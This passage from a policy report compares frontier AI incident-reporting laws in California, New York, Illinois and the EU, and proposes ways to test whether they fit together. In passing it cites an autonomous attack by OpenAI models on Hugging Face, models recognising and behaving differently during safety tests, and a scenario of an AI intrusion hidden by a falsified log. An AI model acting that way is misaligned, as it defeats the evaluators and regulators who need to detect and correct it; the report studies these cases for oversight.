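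New York has almost the same provision, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it reports to the federal authorities. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits, and following it satisfies the whole Act. The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one such rule, although none seems to exist yet.

No state appears to have used these provisions. New York's and Illinois's aren't in force, and California has little to designate because no federal law requires developers to report incidents of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would require a report within 24 hours, according to National Law Review. If it passed in its July form, it would override the state reporting duties, leaving no state report for a federal one to replace. The provisions would be most useful if Congress set only a minimum standard. A single federal report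 could then satisfy California. It could also satisfy New York, if the developer sent the state a copy, and Illinois, if the federal audit rules were strict enough.

None of the provisions covers reports made to another state or to the EU, so a developer that has told the AI Office everything must still file a separate report in each state that requires one. Regulators can share some information with each other. The AI Act lets European authorities pass information to American ones, and New York can send reports to other government bodies. It is doubtful whether California has the power to share with other states.

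### A copied definition and a changed deadline

New York's RAISE bill originally had a broader definition. The bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, covered a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It didn't require an injury, so the hypothetical intrusion might well have qualified. The 2026 amendments replaced this approach with California's four categories.

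Legislators did better on timing. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. The legislature got a 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger. New York therefore has a shorter deadline for a narrower set of events, and Illinois copied both.

This is displacement in New York and layering in Illinois. Path dependence is a plausible explanation for the definition, because New York gave up a broader one in a deal to match California. Lobbying could also explain that change. Path dependence is a less plausible explanation for the deadline, because New York's legislature won a shorter one even though Hochul had at first treated her proposal as a best offer.

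In the EU, the Commission is adapting a definition written for products to cover models. It can revise its guidelines fairly easily, but only a court ruling or a change to the Act would settle how the definition applies to models.

California may soon provide a better test. After the Hugging Face attack, an executive order directed state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers similar losses of control. LawAI proposes making any autonomous cyberattack by a model reportable, even if it causes no harm or the model is below the compute threshold. If California adopted that proposal and the other two states kept the old text, the hypothetical intrusion would be reportable only in California, which has the longest deadline.

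## Who checks whether the rules fit together

California's reporting rules miss most AI intrusions that injure nobody. New York and Illinois copied that gap, and no public body seems to have had the job of noticing it. Across frontier AI rules generally, legislators, regulators and companies each look after their own documents, and hardly anyone checks how the documents work together.

### Packaging and patching

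Howlett and Rayner distinguish two ways to make a set of rules fit together. Packaging means designing the rules together to support one another. Patching means repairing a set that has already built up, much as a software company fixes flaws in an operating system instead of writing a new one.

Packaging suits a new field, or one whose old rules have collapsed. Frontier AI was very new in 2023, but nobody could have packaged all its rules, because the legislatures in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington each had authority over only some of them.

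Rules that accumulate over time often fit together badly even when the people adding them are careful, partly because existing rules have defenders. After several rounds of changes, the set may no longer follow its original plan, if it ever had one. Opponents who are too weak to repeal a rule can often still block the updates it needs. Migone and Howlett (2024), in *The purpose of policy portfolios*, add that even a very well designed set can decay as people add to it, so designing rules as a package doesn't remove the need to patch them later.

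Patching can still be good design if whoever does it understands the whole set of rules. A government can, for example, add a small instrument beside an old one and let it grow as the old one's supporters shift to it. A patch can also fix a known fault, as when Illinois dropped one of New York's two triggers for the reporting deadline and the EU postponed duties that depended on unfinished standards. But Illinois also copied New York's undefined term "large frontier model", so its drafters evidently didn't check everything they reused.

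### Five tests of fit

A legislature has to find the faults in a set of rules before it can fix them. It can look for faults in at least five ways, which the table lists from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | Different definitions, deadlines and scope | How people apply the words |
| Scoring regimes against criteria | Weaknesses that several regimes share | How one regime affects another |
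| Simulating cases | Gaps and conflicts for one set of facts | Delay, error and evasion |
| Joint exercises | What companies and regulators would decide and send | Behaviour when money and reputation are at stake |
| Measuring outcomes | Whether harm falls, and at what cost | Which rule was responsible |

Scoring tests fit better than comparing texts only if someone scores the rules as a set, because two laws can each score well on their own and still work badly together.

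Counting rules doesn't test whether they fit together. Migone and Howlett give the example of American abortion law after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, when many states passed simple bans that had very large effects. In AI, the UK has 44 relevant provisions, but none of the binding ones applies to developers of general-purpose models as such.

Much of the published work compares texts. METR (2026) compared the three state laws with the EU's code and noted that the Illinois law bars local governments in the state from regulating frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state and international frameworks have converged on how to govern AI but not on whom to govern. One difference is that SB 1047 included duties for computing suppliers, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack. Comparisons like these need few resources and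 can reveal a gap that nobody would see in a single text, but they depend on careful reading. CSIS, for example, describes the training threshold as a number of operations per second, although the laws count total operations.

### Six regimes on six dimensions

Scoring usually takes one document or regime at a time, as Stelling and colleagues did with company frameworks. In April, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied the method to whole governance arrangements. The study puts six questions from political theory to each one:

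- Legitimacy: do the people it binds get reasons they could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: must those it oversees explain themselves to a body that can impose consequences?
- Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Non-domination: can affected people challenge decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- Resilience: does the arrangement keep working if part of it fails?

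Rost answered each question from laws, official reports and research, and rated the arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing. The sample includes nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because people often propose them as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
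| US regulation of AI medical devices | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| IAEA nuclear inspections | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Frontier companies' voluntary commitments | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Legitimacy and non-domination were under strain in most of the sample. Corrigibility and resilience depended more on how well the institution was designed. Medical device regulation did best, probably because the FDA can order recalls and has decades of practice.

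Rost also argues that disclosure no longer works as a remedy for frontier models. A court could understand sentencing software if the vendor revealed how it worked. But frontier models can recognise safety tests, with nearly 80% accuracy in one study Rost cites, and can behave differently during them. A regulator with full access might therefore still misjudge a model.

The ratings come from one person, who also devised the framework. Rost warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree near the boundary between adequate and strained, and 27 of the 36 ratings are in those two categories. The study also can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions, because the voluntary commitments combine the most capable models with the weakest design. Rost acknowledges this and offers the patterns as hypotheses.

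Rost scored each arrangement separately, which is the study's main limitation for judging whether the rules fit together. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it can't make a company change a model. The voluntary commitments are only strained there, because companies can change their own models. Yet the two arrangements cover many of the same models. If companies act on the institute's findings, the combination may be better than either part, but if they ignore them, the institute adds little. The table's ratings don't distinguish these outcomes. A second rater could score the combination, which would be a useful extension of the study and take little extra work.

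### Forecasting the effects of a policy

GPS-Bench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests how well AI systems can forecast what a policy will do. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, collected 1,233 laws, orders and other instruments. They give a system a policy and the public record from before the decision, and ask three things:

1. Will the policy pass?
2. Which of 34 kinds of actor, such as chipmakers or foreign governments, will it affect?
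3. Will it help or harm each of them?

Human annotators labelled 679 cases from cited evidence. The main tests use policies from 2024 onwards, and the training data comes from earlier years.

A model that read only the bill scored 0.80 at predicting whether it would pass, where guessing would score 0.5. A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so knowing where a bill came from was more useful than reading it. The model reached 0.89 when it also had a list of earlier events. Identifying the affected actors was harder. Untrained models scored at most 0.39 out of 1, and a small model trained on past cases reached 0.62.

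One model that considered every actor together scored 0.77 on help or harm. Separate AI agents that each played one actor scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. This is a reason for caution about testing a set of rules by having agents play the regulators and companies. In one simulation, agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a deal with the other to supply computing power to researchers. In reality, six firms had made parallel commitments to a federal programme. The agents identified two of the right companies but got the arrangement wrong, and a test of whether rules fit together has to get arrangements right.

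The benchmark also scores each policy by itself. It includes earlier events as background, but has no labels for whether two rules conflict, duplicate each other or leave a gap. Le and colleagues could add such labels. For example, lawyers might judge whether one incident report satisfies both California's and New York's rules, and a model could then predict their answer. The team has saved 68 predictions about pending measures to check after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

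### Cases, exercises and costs

Lawyers have done better than agents at simulating cases. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies all three state laws to the attack OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July. Only the category for deception might have covered the attack, and there wasn't enough public information to tell whether it did. The hardest part to establish was a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to know the answers before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help find them.

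Their article tests several frontier laws against one real event, which few other publications do. But two lawyers reading statutes can't show what a tired compliance team would do in practice.

Exercises could show whether the rules fit together, but the known ones had other purposes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that tested how governments respond to a crisis. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional state-backed model for cyberattacks, and then a rival model with few safeguards appeared. The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk.

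The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has included companies in its exercises. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on AI security incidents. The second tested a draft guide to cooperation, which is not about overlapping legal duties. AI companies also rehearse catastrophes privately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, but regulators can't learn much from exercises they don't see.

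The EU has come closest to an official check on a whole set of laws. In November 2025, the Commission opened a Digital Fitness Check to "stress test" its digital legislation (European Commission, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check* reports that the check will examine the rules' cumulative impact, how the laws interact and whether their legal concepts are coherent. The Commission had already compared its Digital Services Act with about fifty other texts, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views* (2025).

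The consultation had drawn slightly under 200 responses by March 2026, when IAPP (2026) reported that the check's scope was still unclear. In *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification*, published in November, the European Commission promises a "deep cleaning" of digital law but announces no result. Even a thorough check would cover only EU law, not the American statutes that apply to the same companies.

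ICLE (2026), a law and economics think tank, told the Commission that governments rarely evaluate the combined burden of such rules, and that late additions to a bill escape the usual impact assessment. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models was one such late addition, and wasn't in the proposal that the Commission assessed in 2021.

Cost studies have a similar gap. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* gives estimates for individual rules. For one set of proposed Californian rules on automated decisions, officials assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000 per business in the first year. Adding up separate estimates can overstate the total when one piece of work serves several laws. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 hours to write a safety framework for California and 200 more to adapt it for each of the other two states. Three separate estimates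 of 1,000 hours each would total 3,000 hours, but the developer would spend 1,400.

As of early December 2026, no official impact assessment, fitness check, joint exercise or compliance-cost study appears to cover several frontier AI instruments together.

Outcome data won't soon show whether the rules fit together. The states will anonymise their yearly summaries of incident reports, and California will also aggregate its own, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. If the three states' summaries each mention one intrusion, readers may not be able to tell whether there were three intrusions or one that a company reported to every state.

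### Reviews and expiry dates

Some of the legal texts schedule their own checks.

| Check | What it examines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112, as adopted in 2024 | Banned practices and high-risk uses every year; the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that | A report, with proposed amendments if needed |
| California's SB 53 | The definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers, every year from 2027 | Recommendations to the legislature |
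| Federal draft of June 2026 | The override of state laws, after three years | The override ends unless Congress renews it |

None of these covers the whole set of rules. The EU's evaluation is the most thorough, but it covers only one statute, and frontier AI will have changed a great deal by 2029.

In California's review, the Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, but the statute doesn't mention other states' laws. If California updated its definition of a frontier model, the definition could therefore stop matching those in New York and Illinois without anyone having studied the effect. The review also doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and California needed a separate executive order to start work on that definition after the Hugging Face attack.

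Of the three, the expiry clause comes closest to a check on whether the rules fit together, because it concerns the relationship between federal and state law. But it would only have forced a decision. Congress could have renewed the override without reading any state laws, or let it lapse because members were busy with something else. An expiry date would work better with a duty to publish a comparison of federal and state rules a year beforehand.

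The states' rules on accepting federal incident reports contain another small check, but it compares only two instruments at a time.

### When overlap helps

Rules can fit together well even when several serve the same purpose. The economist Jan Tinbergen suggested in 1952 that governments should have roughly as many tools as goals, partly because redundant tools cost money to run. Howlett and Rayner note that some redundancy can still make a government more likely to reach its goal.

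How much overlapping rules help depends on whether they miss the same incidents. Suppose each reporting rule misses 30% of serious incidents. If three rules missed incidents independently, only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would escape all three. If the three rules share a definition, they miss the same incidents, and 30% still escape. Adding one rule with an independent definition would cut that to 9%. The EU's code is therefore probably a more useful backup for California's law than the New York and Illinois copies, although the copies would still help if California's officials were slow to act or a court struck down the state's law.

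The other argument for overlap is that jurisdictions can experiment. This works less well for frontier AI than for schools, because the same few companies fall under every law. If Illinois's audits made companies safer, Californians would benefit too, and a comparison of the two states would show no difference. Reporting deadlines are easier to study, because New York will often receive a report of an incident well before California does. If California is allowed to exchange reports, officials could check what the early report got wrong and whether its speed helped anyone.

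In Rost's sentencing case, American courts use several different tools under different state rules, so no single failure can compromise the whole system. But nobody monitors the tools nationally, and the states don't share data on how well they work. For frontier AI, a more serious problem than paperwork is that five offices could receive the same report and each assume that another is dealing with it.

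Overlapping rules seem worth keeping where they differ in substance and someone compares the results. Identical rules with separate filing systems provide much less benefit for their cost.

### A joint exercise for 2027

A joint exercise could test the reporting rules once New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Three developers that have signed the EU's code would each send about six people from their security and compliance teams. The AI Office and the four state offices that receive reports would send two each. The total would be about 28 people, compared with 15 to 20 in each of the European exercises. Companies might decline to come, but requiring them to take part would have a precedent. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks,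 and proposes the same for AI.

The laws should clearly require reports in the chosen scenario, since careful reading has already found the cases they don't cover. The intrusion with a falsified log from the previous section would work. Each company learns of the intrusion at hour 0 and of the false log at hour 40, and its own experts conclude at hour 100 that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The three teams work from the same facts in separate rooms and decide what to send to whom. Each office sees only what it receives and may ask only for what the law lets it demand.

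Hurley passes on the advice to define success before an exercise begins in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*. The main measure here would be the time at which any office can name the firm the model attacked and say whether the model still has access. Organisers would also record whether the three teams made the same decisions and how long each extra report took to write.

Reports to New York and Illinois are due by hour 172, even on the most generous reading. The rules would fail the test if, in any of the three runs, a company had met every deadline but no office could identify the victim by that hour. This could easily happen, because the states require so little detail. The rules would also fail if two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether the same office should get a report. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, since people who know regulators are watching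 will probably report more readily than in a real incident.
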